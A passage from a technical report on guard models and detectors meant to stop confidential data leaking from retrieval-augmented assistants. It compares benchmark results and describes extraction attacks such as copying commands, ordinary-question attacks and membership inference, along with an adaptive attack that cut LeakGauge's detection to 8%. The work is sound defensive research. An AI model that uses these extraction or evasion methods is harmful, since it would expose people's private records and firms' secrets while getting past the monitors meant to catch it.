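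Only 1,888 of the training items, about 2%, were real conversations, and Rao and colleagues took the harm labels for these from OpenAI's moderation service. That service has no privacy category, so it could label a real request for confidential information as harmless. GPT-4 labelled much of the synthetic data. In a check of 500 items, its labels agreed with human annotators on 92% of harmful-prompt judgements but only 82% of harmful-response judgements, which matter most for leaks.

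The Qwen Team used a much larger set of more than 1.19 million examples, but scale alone does not solve the problem. For each category, developers chose keywords and asked a model to write prompts containing them. The keywords for explosives included names of specific substances. A leaked contract has no equivalent keywords, because its words also appear in public contracts.

The Qwen Team also wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, so that the guard would not treat a harmless verb as a warning sign. In its example, one prompt asks how to make a bomb and the other how to make a cake, so the label depends on the one word that differs. In an equivalent pair for leaks, the question and answer would be identical, but only one of the two readers would be authorised. Unless the input also identified the reader, the same text would have two contradictory labels.

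Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context. To create the label, the Qwen Team trained a stricter and a more permissive version of the guard and marked the examples that the two versions classified differently. This method identifies borderline text, but it doesn't identify ordinary text that is proper to disclose to some readers and not to others.

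Benchmarks tend to leave out such cases as well. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for filtering prompts and answers across 11 harm categories, including Privacy. It used only moderation prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes every request that is harmless from one person and improper from another.

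### Four answers under Llama Guard's privacy definition

The definition on the Llama Guard 4 model card requires the information to be personal, sensitive, nonpublic and able to undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. The following table applies these conditions to four answers that a company's or hospital's assistant might give.

| Answer | Is it a leak? | Result under the definition |
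|---|---|---|
| A patient's record, shown to a clerk with no part in the patient's care | Yes | Covered if it includes details such as a home address; doubtful for a diagnosis alone |
| An internal price list, shown to a customer | Yes | Not covered |
| A research report that the company bought, copied for someone outside the licence | Yes | Not covered |
| A colleague's salary, shown to payroll staff | No | Wrongly flagged if a salary counts as a threat to financial security |

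The patient's record fits the definition best, but the fit is still incomplete. A diagnosis is personal, sensitive and usually nonpublic. However, disclosing it may cause shame or lead to job loss without exposing the patient to violence, hacking or theft, so a strict reader could decide that the last condition fails. Meta's broader wording removes this doubt by covering all sensitive personal information about private individuals. Under either wording, though, disclosure to the patient's own doctor would get the same verdict as disclosure to the clerk, because neither wording mentions the recipient.

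The price list fails the first condition because it is not about a person. The intellectual-property category may not cover it either. Many legal systems protect trade secrets, but Meta's category concerns the rights of a third party, and the company that runs the assistant is not obviously a third party to its own conversations. Even if the category covered the company's own secrets, nothing in a list of products and prices distinguishes a secret list from one on the company's website.

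The research report also falls outside the privacy definition. The intellectual-property category fits it better, because the publisher is a third party and may have forbidden copying. But whether a particular copy breaks the licence depends on a contract that the guard does not receive. Meta similarly acknowledges on the model card that evaluating intellectual property fully may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems where this hazard is especially important. If the company had written the report itself, the third-party condition would cause the same problem as it does for the price list.

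The opposite error can occur when a payroll officer asks for an employee's salary. The salary is personal, sensitive and nonpublic, so Meta's broader wording would clearly cover it. MLCommons' narrower definition might not, since knowing what people earn does not give access to their money. It would cover the number of the account the company pays the salary into, because bank account numbers are one of its examples. Payroll staff need this information to do their work, so a guard that applied the definition perfectly would repeatedly interrupt them while letting the price list through to the customer.

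### Policies written by the operator

Operators can go beyond these definitions and add confidentiality to the things a guard looks for. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy along with the content to classify and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes another guard model for user-defined policies. Meta lets operators rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, and Amazon Bedrock lets them describe topics that an assistant must not discuss.

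This is an improvement for the price list. The operator could write, "Do not give customers wholesale prices or planned price changes," and a capable model would recognise many answers that break the rule, including paraphrases, which no fixed privacy category would have flagged. If only customers use the assistant, the guard does not need the user's identity, because no user is permitted to see this information.

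Operators must anticipate what needs protection when they write the policy. For its comparison with Llama Guard, *DynaGuard* adds a fifteenth category, Policy Violations, to Llama Guard's prompt. The category forbids responses that break any part of the operator's policy and explicitly allows responses unrelated to the policy. If the operator forgets to mention acquisition plans, an answer about an acquisition is unrelated to the policy and counts as safe. Writing a complete policy may take a lot of work. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, and note that a privacy violation can mean very different things on social media and in human resources.

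If an assistant serves several groups, the operator also has to give the guard facts about the reader. A guard cannot apply even a clear rule, such as "Only payroll staff may see other people's salaries", if its input contains only the question and answer. The company's login system could add the reader's verified role to that input. When GPT-OSS Safeguard correctly judged the test contexts of Jing and colleagues, it had both a written policy and evidence of permission.

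Some rules also require information about the source. A policy may forbid quotations from documents marked "restricted", but the language model can reproduce a paragraph without the heading that carries this label, and the guard then can't tell where the paragraph came from. The operator would need to pass the source's label and access list to the guard along with the answer, and perhaps a record of earlier answers if the policy limits how much of a report one person may copy. Even if the guard accepts any policy, someone has to build the connections that supply this information.

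### Separate filters for personal data

Cloud providers also sell filters that detect personal data separately from the usual harm categories. Amazon Bedrock's filter can block or mask items such as card numbers, phone numbers and names, and Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's services offer similar detection. Operators can often add their own patterns, such as the format of an employee number. In the four examples, such a filter could remove the patient's address and identity number even if the guard model classified the record as safe.

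However, the diagnosis may remain, and a reader who already knows which patient the answer is about would still learn it. The price list contains no personal data, so the filter would need a special pattern, such as a product code, which may also appear in public catalogues. The research report may contain only ordinary prose, with no pattern to match. The filter would also mask the bank account number for the payroll officer unless the operator exempted payroll staff, which again requires verifying the user's role.

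Microsoft's separate detector for protected material detects known published text, such as song lyrics and news articles, so it does not cover confidential reports, which are unpublished.

Knowing a company's vocabulary does not replace knowing its permissions either. Desai and colleagues built SafeGPT to stop employees from sending confidential data to language models, and gave it a knowledge graph (a map of connected terms) drawn from a company's internal documents. On simulated business prompts, the system caught 68.2% of the unsafe ones, the same share as simple pattern matching. But it also flagged 78.6% of the safe ones, compared with 50.0% for pattern matching, because the graph made it flag proprietary terms in harmless contexts. An internal project name shows that a text concerns the company's business, but most people who use the name at work are allowed to discuss the project.

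## Testing whether a guard model flags leakage

A guard's category list shows what its developers meant it to recognise. Finding out whether the guard reduces leakage requires running attacks with it in place. Zhang and colleagues added three defences, one at a time, to a RAG system, ran the six attacks from their LeakDojo benchmark against each, and measured how much text still leaked.

### Three defences against six attacks

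Two of the defences are guard models from Meta. Llama Guard 3 screens for the content hazards in its harm taxonomy, and Prompt Guard 2 screens for injected instructions. The third is a purpose-written intent check that uses a general language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to classify whether the user is trying to extract data with each query.

The table gives cumulative chunk leakage. TGTB and GEN-PIDE send queries that do not depend on the system's answers, while the other four attacks adjust their queries based on those answers.

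| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 | Intent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 7.3% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5% | 56.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| PoR | 48.7% | 48.7% | 12.4% | 0.2% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| IKEA, with a copying command added | 13.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 30.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Average | 27.5% | 27.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

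Llama Guard 3 made no practical difference. Leakage with the guard was within 0.7 points of leakage with no defense, and the attacks' results vary far more than that from run to run. In a separate experiment with PoR on medical texts, Zhang and colleagues changed only how randomly the model chose its words, and leakage ranged from 39.4% to 56.5%. The slight rise under RAG-Thief is therefore not evidence that the guard helped the attacker.

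Prompt Guard 2 did much better with 86 million parameters, about a ninetieth of Llama Guard 3's eight billion, so size cannot explain the gap. The gap probably comes from what each model is built to detect. All six attacks contained an open command to copy the retrieved text, which resembles the injected instructions that Prompt Guard is built to find but does not fit any of Llama Guard's categories. The intent check's instructions explicitly list attempts to extract large amounts of proprietary text, and it held leakage to 2.0% or less under all six attacks. When requests disguised the demand for text, leakage exceeded 50% in the worst case for each of the three defences.

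The comparison is fair only if the settings were the same in every column. Zhang and colleagues tested the undefended system and the intent check with FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, using the model DeepSeek-V3, a query rewriter and a reranker. They do not state the settings for the two guards. But they printed the intent-check results twice, once beside the undefended figures and once beside the guards' figures, and all 12 numbers match, so the settings were almost certainly the same.

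They also do not state which text each guard received. If Llama Guard 3 received only the queries, the result shows that it does not classify a copying command as harmful. If it received the answers as well, it also failed to flag long passages of copied text. An operator who plans to run the guard only on answers needs to know whether the test included them.

The result also depends on the choice of documents. FiQA is public and concerns money more than named people, so an answer copied from it is harmless under Llama Guard's privacy definition, and "safe" is the correct output. Patient records or the Enron emails contain more of the personal information that the privacy category covers, so Llama Guard might have caught some of those leaks. The test strongly suggests that Llama Guard does not detect extraction as such, but it is weak evidence about leaks of personal data.

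The test also doesn't cover attackers who ask ordinary questions. IKEA normally works that way, but Zhang and colleagues gave it a copying command so that their word-overlap measure could score it. That measure also overstates how well the intent check works. The check deletes the command from a suspicious query and passes on the rest, so the retriever still fetches documents and the model may still paraphrase them.

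A wider experiment shows the size of this gap. It combined the intent check with a filter on answers and covered three models and four collections. Leakage was zero in most runs and never above 10.0%, but with DeepSeek-V3 the attackers' queries still brought between 9.4% and 80.8% of the possible distinct chunks into the prompt. The defence stopped most of the copying, but the experiment did not measure how many facts the answers revealed in paraphrase.

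Finally, the test includes no queries from legitimate users. A defence that rejected every query would score 0% in every row, so the low figures for Prompt Guard 2 and the intent check should be reported with false positive rates.

Waibl and colleagues report results for Prompt Guard 2, though not on questions to a RAG system. On two public sets of prompt injections, it caught about 58% of the attacks and raised almost no false alarms. But it wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. It appears to react to the form of a request, which helps against explicit commands to copy text but could also lead it to flag legitimate requests that are worded unusually.

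### Llama Guard 3 on the actions of AI agents

Llama Guard 3 does better when a violation looks harmful. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested the same eight-billion-parameter version on a hand-made set of 60 tool calls by AI agents, such as emails and payments. Some of the calls broke a security policy. The guard flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. The set includes emails that send personal data to unapproved recipients, which is close to exfiltration, but the 85% is the rate for all the policies combined.

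The guard did worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text from an untrusted source can take over an agent. It flagged 19 of 35 attackers' goals (54%) and 10% of 97 ordinary user tasks. Because there were so few goals, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% is wide, from about 38% to 70%. The guard also received each goal without the email or web page that would have carried it, so the test does not measure how well the guard finds an injection inside a retrieved document.

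Ray attributes the drop to the harm taxonomy, which transfers only partly from harmful content to the rules that agents must follow. The leakage results fit this explanation, since an instruction to send money to a stranger may look wrong on its own, but a copied answer about mortgages does not.

### Privacy scores in two benchmarks

Guard benchmarks often include a privacy score, which a buyer could easily mistake for evidence about leaks. Waibl and colleagues tested guards on 100 harmful requests about privacy and 100 harmful answers to them. Kang and colleagues tested them on examples that break rules taken from the GDPR. The table shows the share flagged by each of four guards that appear in both benchmarks.

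| Guard | Privacy requests | Privacy answers | GDPR violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 92.0% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.0% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.2% | 72.0% | 10.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 4 scores well on one benchmark and very poorly on the other. One probable reason is that the GDPR regulates how organisations collect, store and use personal data, so an example can violate it without disclosing anything. A guard trained to recognise exposed private details is unlikely to flag a plan to keep customer records for too long. Newer versions did not do better on the GDPR examples. Llama Guard 2 flagged 60.2% of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged 24.5%.

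WildGuard scores above 90% throughout, but its GDPR result hides a large number of false alarms. Kang and colleagues also report F1, which combines recall *R*, the share of violations flagged, with precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If half the examples are violations, a guard that flags everything has *R* = 1 and *P* = 0.5, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. This is a reasonable baseline because the benchmark pairs unsafe examples with safe ones. WildGuard's F1 on the GDPR examples was 66.4%, no better than flagging everything. The smaller Granite Guardian model reached 78.2% with almost the same recall, so it was considerably better at telling safe examples from unsafe ones.

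Even a guard with high recall and few false alarms on these tests might miss leaks, because leaks look so different from the test examples. Waibl and colleagues define privacy harm as doxxing (publishing someone's private details), surveillance, stalking and the disclosure of personal data. One of their sample requests asks how to see someone's browsing history secretly, and the answer recommends spying software. A guard can recognise the bad intent in both the request and the answer, but a colleague's polite question about Ruth Adeyemi's leaving date shows no sign of it.

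The answers in that benchmark also came from a language model that had no confidential documents to disclose. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether its harmful claims were true, because a guard's task in their test is to classify intent and type of content. But an answer that states a colleague's salary is a leak only if the figure is real, and an invented figure may differ from the real one by a single digit.

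The harmless examples are also a problem because they leave out borderline requests. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 and caught 93.0% of the privacy requests, which is an excellent result for content moderation. But the 0% false positive rate doesn't measure how often the guard would interrupt payroll staff.

Kang and colleagues set a harder task because their safe examples keep the topic of the unsafe ones but reverse the intent. The safe and unsafe examples still differ in their text, however. Neither benchmark includes the same text twice, once for an authorised reader and once for an unauthorised one.

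A low privacy score is more informative than a high one, because a guard that misses most open requests to spy on someone is unlikely to flag a private fact in a polite answer. An operator can therefore use these benchmarks to rule guards out.

### Adding the retrieved documents to the input

The guard's standard input contains no retrieved documents. Adding them would let the guard detect when an answer copies a confidential memo, but it would also make the verdicts less stable, as She and colleagues found in October 2025 with harmless Wikipedia passages. At the rate they measured, about 109 verdicts in 1,000 similar queries would change for reasons unrelated to leaks, mostly for the worse.

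The passages supply only part of what the guard needs to detect leaks, so including them may not justify that drawback. With the memo in its input, a guard could in principle detect that the answer repeats it. It would still need a category that forbids the repetition and reliable information about who is reading. In the study by Jing and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had evidence about permission but no suitable category, and it allowed most of the forbidden actions.

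Retrieved text may also come from an attacker. Ray inserted one short, misleading passage into the input of 11 general models acting as guards. For eight of them, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. An operator who passes documents to a guard therefore has to treat them as untrusted, just as the main model should.

The repair could still work, because training a guard on conversations with retrieved passages might make it more stable. But an operator should test the guard with the changed input as if it were a new guard, on both leaks and the harmful content it used to catch.

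### A test for an operator's own system

The direct evidence rests on few models. Zhang and colleagues tested two guard models, both from Meta, and Qwen3Guard's result concerns agents' actions rather than leaked documents. Anyone considering a different guard, or a different input for the same guard, should measure it on matched cases. An operator can set up such a test on a separate copy of the system:

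1. Write a collection of invented documents, each with one protected fact and a list of people who may read it. Invented facts keep real secrets out of the test, and the model cannot know them from its training.
2. For each document, prepare an overt query that demands the retrieved text and an ordinary question whose answer contains the protected fact.
3. Turn off the access checks on retrieval, so that the protected chunk can reach the model. Otherwise a good result may be due to those checks and not to the guard.
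4. Generate one answer to each query and give the guard the same text twice, once as if for an authorised reader and once as if for an unauthorised one.
5. Before looking at the verdicts, label each answer as a verbatim leak, a fact-level leak or no disclosure, on the assumption that the reader is unauthorised.

The fifth step is necessary because some attempts fail, since the retriever may miss the document or the model may refuse. A guard that does not flag a refusal has not missed a leak, so results for an answer guard should count only answers that disclosed the fact. Results for a query guard should count all attempts.

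Suppose that an operator tests a guard that reads both queries and answers, using 60 documents, and that every query succeeds. The guard might raise these alarms:

| Query | Unauthorised reader | Authorised reader |
|---|---|---|
| Overt demand for the text | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Ordinary question | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The guard catches 57 of 120 leaks (47.5%), but this average is misleading because it catches 90% of the overt attempts and only 5% of the ordinary queries. The columns for authorised and unauthorised readers are identical, which shows that the guard flags overt demands regardless of the reader's permission. A test that compared only overt attempts by unauthorised readers with ordinary questions by authorised ones would hide this, because the guard would seem to catch 90% of leaks with 5% false alarms.

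Such a guard may still be worth having against overt attempts, as long as the operator has another defence against ordinary questions.

Ray used a similar paired design to test whether models' risk scores depend on where an instruction comes from. The two versions in each of the 123 pairs had the same tool call and instruction, but the instruction came from the trusted user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. Ray measured the share of pairs in which the model gave the tool-output version the higher risk score, counting ties as half. A model whose scores didn't depend on the source would get 0.5.

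A model with 0.5 billion parameters got exactly 0.5, one with 3 billion got 0.561, and one with 7 billion got 0.967. The 3-billion-parameter model had 15 correct pairs and 108 ties, so the difference rarely affected its output. An operator can calculate the same figure for a guard that returns scores. The figure would be 0.5 for the guard in the table, which gives both readers the same verdict.

The operator should save the guard's complete input for every case, including the category list, any written policy, the conversation, the passages and the reader's role. A result obtained with one set of instructions may not hold for another, even with the same model. When Waibl and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify requests, its accuracy was 93.9% with a one-line instruction and 86.1% with a longer one in the style of a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the longer instruction,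 at 84.5% compared with 74.5%.

The operator also needs to decide in advance how to count unclear or missing verdicts. Qwen3Guard's larger version detected 94.9% of all harmful requests in the same benchmark when "controversial" counted as an alarm, but 82.3% when it did not. The open model gpt-oss-20b returned no usable verdict for about a fifth of the requests, and the published rates leave these cases out. A leakage test should count an answer without a verdict as passed if the deployed system would show it to the user, and as flagged if the system would withhold it.

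Once the basic test works, the operator can repeat it with more information in the guard's input. One version could add the retrieved passages, and another the reader's verified role and a written rule about who may see what. If the guard uses the role properly, the alarm rate should stay high or rise for unauthorised readers and fall for authorised ones. If both rates rise or fall together, the guard has only become stricter or more lenient.

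Results should be reported separately for each kind of leak, and for personal data and business information, which a guard's categories may cover very unequally. Each group therefore needs enough cases. The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues has 100 harmful examples per category, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way. If a guard misses all 60 leaks of some kind, its true detection rate for them could still be as high as about 5%.

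Saved queries work for comparing guards, but they can't show how an attacker responds to being blocked. Ray ran AI agents on 389 tasks with and without a model that could block their actions. Blocking prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only with blocking on, because the agent took different steps after an action was refused. A person whose query fails can also try something else. The final version of the test should therefore run complete sessions with the guard on and count what has leaked by the end.

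## Screening queries before an answer is written

A system can prevent a leak by recognising an extraction attempt before the language model answers. Prompt Guard and LeakDojo's intent check use the query's text to detect such attempts. Other screens use evidence that becomes available after the system retrieves documents or passes the prompt to the model.

| Evidence | What a screen can detect | What the screen needs |
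|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query | A command to copy retrieved text | The query |
| Relation to the collection | A query unusually far from every document, or unusually close to one | The retriever's similarity scores |
| The model's reaction | A prompt that makes disclosure a likely next step | Token probabilities or internal activations |

The retriever calculates similarity scores anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Probabilities and activations are harder to obtain, because many companies use a model that someone else runs.

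### The wording of the query

In a paper presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, Qi and colleagues compared six extraction attacks and four defences on four collections: medical conversations, the Enron emails, text from Harry Potter and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. One defence was a query classifier similar to LeakDojo's intent check, except that it rejects a malicious query outright, so the system retrieves nothing for it.

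The classifier blocked most queries from five of the attacks but was ineffective against IKEA, which asks ordinary questions. The five attacks steer the retriever in different ways, but the benchmark gave them all the same command to copy the retrieved text. These results therefore show that the classifier recognised that command, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a less obvious one.

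Without a command, IKEA obtains much less of the original wording. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical texts, the answers it elicited scored 0.23 and 1.98 out of 100 for word overlap with the retrieved text, while two attacks with a command scored between 53 and 100. A publisher that only wants to protect the wording of its articles might accept that, but a hospital could not, because a leaked diagnosis is just as damaging when paraphrased.

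Qi and colleagues measured how much the attacks extracted, but not how often the classifier refused legitimate questions. False refusals could be common in a document assistant, because legitimate users, such as a lawyer who wants the exact text of a termination clause, also ask the model to copy what it has retrieved.

### Queries too far from the documents

A standard retriever returns the *k* closest chunks even if none of them is relevant. An attacker can exploit this to cover a large collection, using queries that make little sense but retrieve chunks from different parts of it. These chunks often have low similarity scores, so an operator can set a minimum score and drop any chunk below it.

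The next table shows how this threshold affected retrieval in the same benchmark. Each figure is the number of distinct chunks as a share of all chunks retrieved, averaged over the four collections.

| Attack | What the queries look like | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TK | Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| R-TT | Random but grammatical sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| R-EB | Unnatural strings of words | 56.9% | 28.7% |
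| DGEA | Unnatural strings of words | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Fluent text related to the documents | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold roughly halved the figures for the four attacks that use random or unnatural text but had little effect on CopyBreak. The rise for IKEA is probably due to the threshold also reducing the total number of chunks retrieved, which is the measure's denominator, so it does not show that the threshold helps an attacker.

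On the medical conversations, similarity scores clustered around 0.2 for R-EB and DGEA and around 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removes many results for R-EB and DGEA but few for CopyBreak and IKEA. Raising it to 0.5 or 0.7 brought retrieval close to zero for nearly all the attacks. But recall, the share of relevant documents that the retriever still finds, also fell sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Fluent questions get similar scores whether they come from an attacker or an honest user, so a threshold strict enough to stop the attacker's questions also removes documents that honest users need.

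Embedding models differ in how high they score related texts, so an operator has to choose the threshold using real questions to the company's own system rather than adopt 0.3 by default.

### Queries too close to one document

In *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) use the opposite signal, a query that is unusually similar to one document and to no other. Such a query may come from someone who built it from a document's text to find out whether that document is in the collection.

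Their detector, Mirabel, estimates how high the best of *n* similarity scores would be by chance. It takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of all the scores except the highest, and flags the query if the highest score exceeds

*τ* = *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *n*) + *cσ*/√(2 ln *n*), where *c* = −ln(−ln(1 − *ρ*)).

The operator chooses the significance level, *ρ*. A smaller *ρ* gives fewer false alarms. For example, with 10,000 documents, a mean score of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.08 and *ρ* at 5%, the threshold is about 0.70.

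When Mirabel flags a query, it hides the closest document and lets the model answer from the others, so that the answer resembles one from a system that never held the document. It does this rather than refuse because Choi and colleagues warn that refusals may reveal to an attacker which phrases set off a filter. However, an employee who pastes in a clause to find the contract it came from may also trigger the alarm, and the system would then answer without that contract and without explaining why.

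Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, apply a similar idea to personal identifiers such as phone numbers and passport numbers. They assume that an ordinary question retrieves several related records, while a query aimed at private data retrieves one record that matches much better than the rest. RAG-CT has five steps:

1. Retrieve the *k* closest records and keep their similarity scores *s*. The main tests used *k* = 3.
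2. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, using *pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*).
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, and divide it by ln *k*. The result is 1 if the shares are equal and falls as one record dominates.
4. Calculate the margin *M*, the gap between the two highest scores, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Combine them as *A* = *α*(1 − *H*/ln *k*) + *βM*, and flag the query if *A* reaches a threshold, by default 0.5.

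Suppose an ordinary question gets scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, and a targeted query gets 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35. The normalised entropy is 1.00 for the first and 0.97 for the second, but the margin before rescaling rises from 0.04 to 0.50. With scores in this range, the entropy term hardly matters unless *α* is much larger than *β*. Lyu and colleagues do not give the weights they used, but they report that the combination worked better than entropy or margin alone.

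Tests of RAG-CT used medical conversations and Enron emails. On the medical conversations, with Llama 2 and no defence, between 69% and 93% of the queries in four attacks obtained at least one identifier. With RAG-CT, two simple attacks obtained none from any of the three models in the main comparison. The success rate was 3% to 5% for RAG-Thief and 5% to 8% for Pirate, which LeakDojo calls PoR.

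These rates understate how much text still got out. With Llama 2, Pirate extracted 67 distinct chunks despite RAG-CT, compared with 212 without it. Only 8 of the 100 queries revealed an identifier, and each query retrieved three chunks, so at least 43 of the 67 chunks came from queries counted as failed attacks. A company that wants to protect contracts as well as phone numbers would count those as leaks too.

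The paper plots scores for benign queries but reports no false positive rate. This is a serious gap because an employee who asks for a specific invoice may also get a single close match.

RAG-CT and a minimum similarity threshold catch different attacks. A nonsensical query may get several equally low scores, so RAG-CT is unlikely to flag it, but the threshold removes its results. A query built around one person's record easily passes the threshold, but RAG-CT can flag it because its margin is large. An operator could use both, but they may still miss an attacker's fluent question, which can get moderate scores for several documents, as an honest user's question does.

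### The model's reaction to the prompt

A command to disclose documents changes what the model is likely to write next, and software can measure the change before the model writes anything. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, do this with a detector called LeakGauge. They belong to the group that built LeakDojo, and they released the detector in August 2026. It works as follows:

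1. The system assembles the usual prompt from the operator's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the user's query.
2. LeakGauge appends a fixed sentence that announces a disclosure. For retrieved documents, the sentence is "Based on the above, I will give the RAG contexts".
3. The model processes the prompt and the sentence in a single pass, without generating any text. For each token of the sentence, which is a word or part of a word, the software reads the probability that the model assigned to it.
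4. The logarithms of these probabilities form a short list of numbers, *ℓₜ* = log *P*(*zₜ* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *zₜ*₋₁), where *x* is the prompt and *zₜ* is token number *t* of the sentence.
5. A neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units converts the list into a risk score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score is below the alarm threshold, the system drops the sentence and the model answers normally. Because the sentence came last, the system can reuse its calculations for the prompt.

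An announcement that the documents will follow is a natural continuation of a command to repeat them, but not of a question about parental leave. The small network learns this difference from labelled examples. The training set for document leaks had 12,454 prompts, two-thirds of them attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested LeakGauge on 11 open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used 83 attack templates and kept 30% of them out of training. They report an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.996 on unseen attacks, across the tasks of protecting retrieved documents and protecting the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions.

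For documents alone, the AUROC was 0.954 to 0.996 when only the attacks were new, and 0.965 to 0.999 when the collections were new as well. When both were new, LeakGauge caught 94.6% to 99.8% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. These results are strong, especially because the training texts came from Wikipedia and finance, while the test texts were emails, medical documents and scientific claims.

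The meaning of the added sentence matters. In tests with system prompts, replacing it with a remark about a weekend trip reduced the AUROC by 0.178 on average. Using the opening words of the secret text instead of an announcement also worked less well. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of this version fell from 0.923 to 0.647 when the secret text was in Japanese instead of English, while the announcement scored 0.983 on the Japanese text. An operator therefore doesn't have to build a separate detector for each protected document.

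However, all the tested attacks contained an instruction to disclose something. Some disguised the instruction as a formatting task, and others asked for a translation instead of a copy, so LeakGauge covers more than simple demands to repeat text. The tests did not include attacks such as IKEA, which contain no such instruction.

### LeakGauge compared with other detectors

Zhang and colleagues compared LeakGauge with other detectors only on attempts to obtain the system prompt. They ran the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, with test attacks from a different collection than the training attacks. The text-only detectors were Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard (another injection classifier), and GPT-4.1 mini acting as a judge. Another detector, I'vDtL, used the model's internal activations.

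| Detector | AUROC | Best F1 | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, as released | 0.838 | 0.866 | 33.3% | 5.23 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, further trained | 0.927 | 0.870 | 85.4% | 5.23 ms |
| PIGuard, as released | 0.921 | 0.870 | 66.7% | 1.04 ms |
| PIGuard, further trained | 0.961 | 0.858 | 87.2% | 1.04 ms |
| GPT-4.1 mini | – | 0.932 | – | 2,155 ms |
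| I'vDtL | 0.995 | 0.987 | 94.7% | 70.91 ms |
| LeakGauge | 0.996 | 0.983 | 96.3% | 10.34 ms |

LeakGauge clearly beat the text-only classifiers, but much of their weakness came from a lack of training on extraction attempts. Further training on such attempts raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 33.3% to 85.4%. An operator who cannot use LeakGauge could therefore still improve detection a lot by training a text classifier this way.

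The F1 of 0.983 is somewhat optimistic because it uses the threshold that gave the best result, while an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The 10.34-millisecond time is for one request at a time on two data-centre GPUs, and GPT-4.1 mini's much longer time includes sending the request over the internet.

False alarms were more frequent on harmless requests that looked like attacks. Zhang and colleagues wrote 550 of these, including requests to preserve the exact wording of an email that the user had pasted in. LeakGauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of them with Llama-3.1-8B and 22.2% with the much larger GLM-5.2. The researchers then tried a sentence that described the user's request instead of announcing the model's next action. The false positive rate rose to 8.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and fell to 9.6% with GLM-5.2, and the detector caught more attacks on both models.

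All 550 requests in the test concerned text that the user had supplied. None resembled a lawyer's request for the exact words of a retrieved clause, which is a harder case because it does ask the model to disclose a document.

LeakGauge was also vulnerable to attackers who knew how it worked. One experiment used an automated attack with full access to Llama-3.1-8B to extract system prompts. LeakGauge caught 78.2% of the successful leaks when the attack wasn't designed to evade it, but only 8.0% when the attack was also designed to keep the risk score low. Adding a second detector with a different sentence, unknown to the attacker, raised the rate to 97.6%. When the attack targeted both detectors, the rate was 75.5%. Operators should therefore use more than one sentence and keep them secret.

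LeakGauge needs less access to the model than methods that read activations, but more than a text classifier does. The software that runs the model has to report log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt. Two common open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, do this, so LeakGauge is practical for a company that runs an open model itself. A company that uses a model through a provider's API can use LeakGauge only if the provider returns these values.

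The operator should also expect to retrain the small network after changing models. A network trained on one model often worked on another from the same family, but for some transfers between models, its accuracy was close to that of guessing.

### Comparing a query with the user's history

In *ControlNet*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) also look inside the model, but they take account of who is asking as well. For each user or role, the operator collects past legitimate queries and documents and runs them through the model. ControlNet stores the resulting activations, the numbers the model calculates at a given layer.

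When a new query arrives, ControlNet adds up the squared distances between its activations and the stored ones. This total is called the activation shift index, and a high value means the query differs from what this user normally asks. A simple classifier then accepts or rejects the query. ControlNet can also adjust the activations of a suspicious query to steer the model away from a harmful answer.

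In principle, this could distinguish between two people who ask the same question. A request for last month's revenue would be normal for a hospital's accountant but unusual for a doctor. To test this, Yao and colleagues worked with local hospitals to build a set of more than 20,000 examples for four roles: medical staff, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. They counted a request as an attack if it sought information that belonged to another role.

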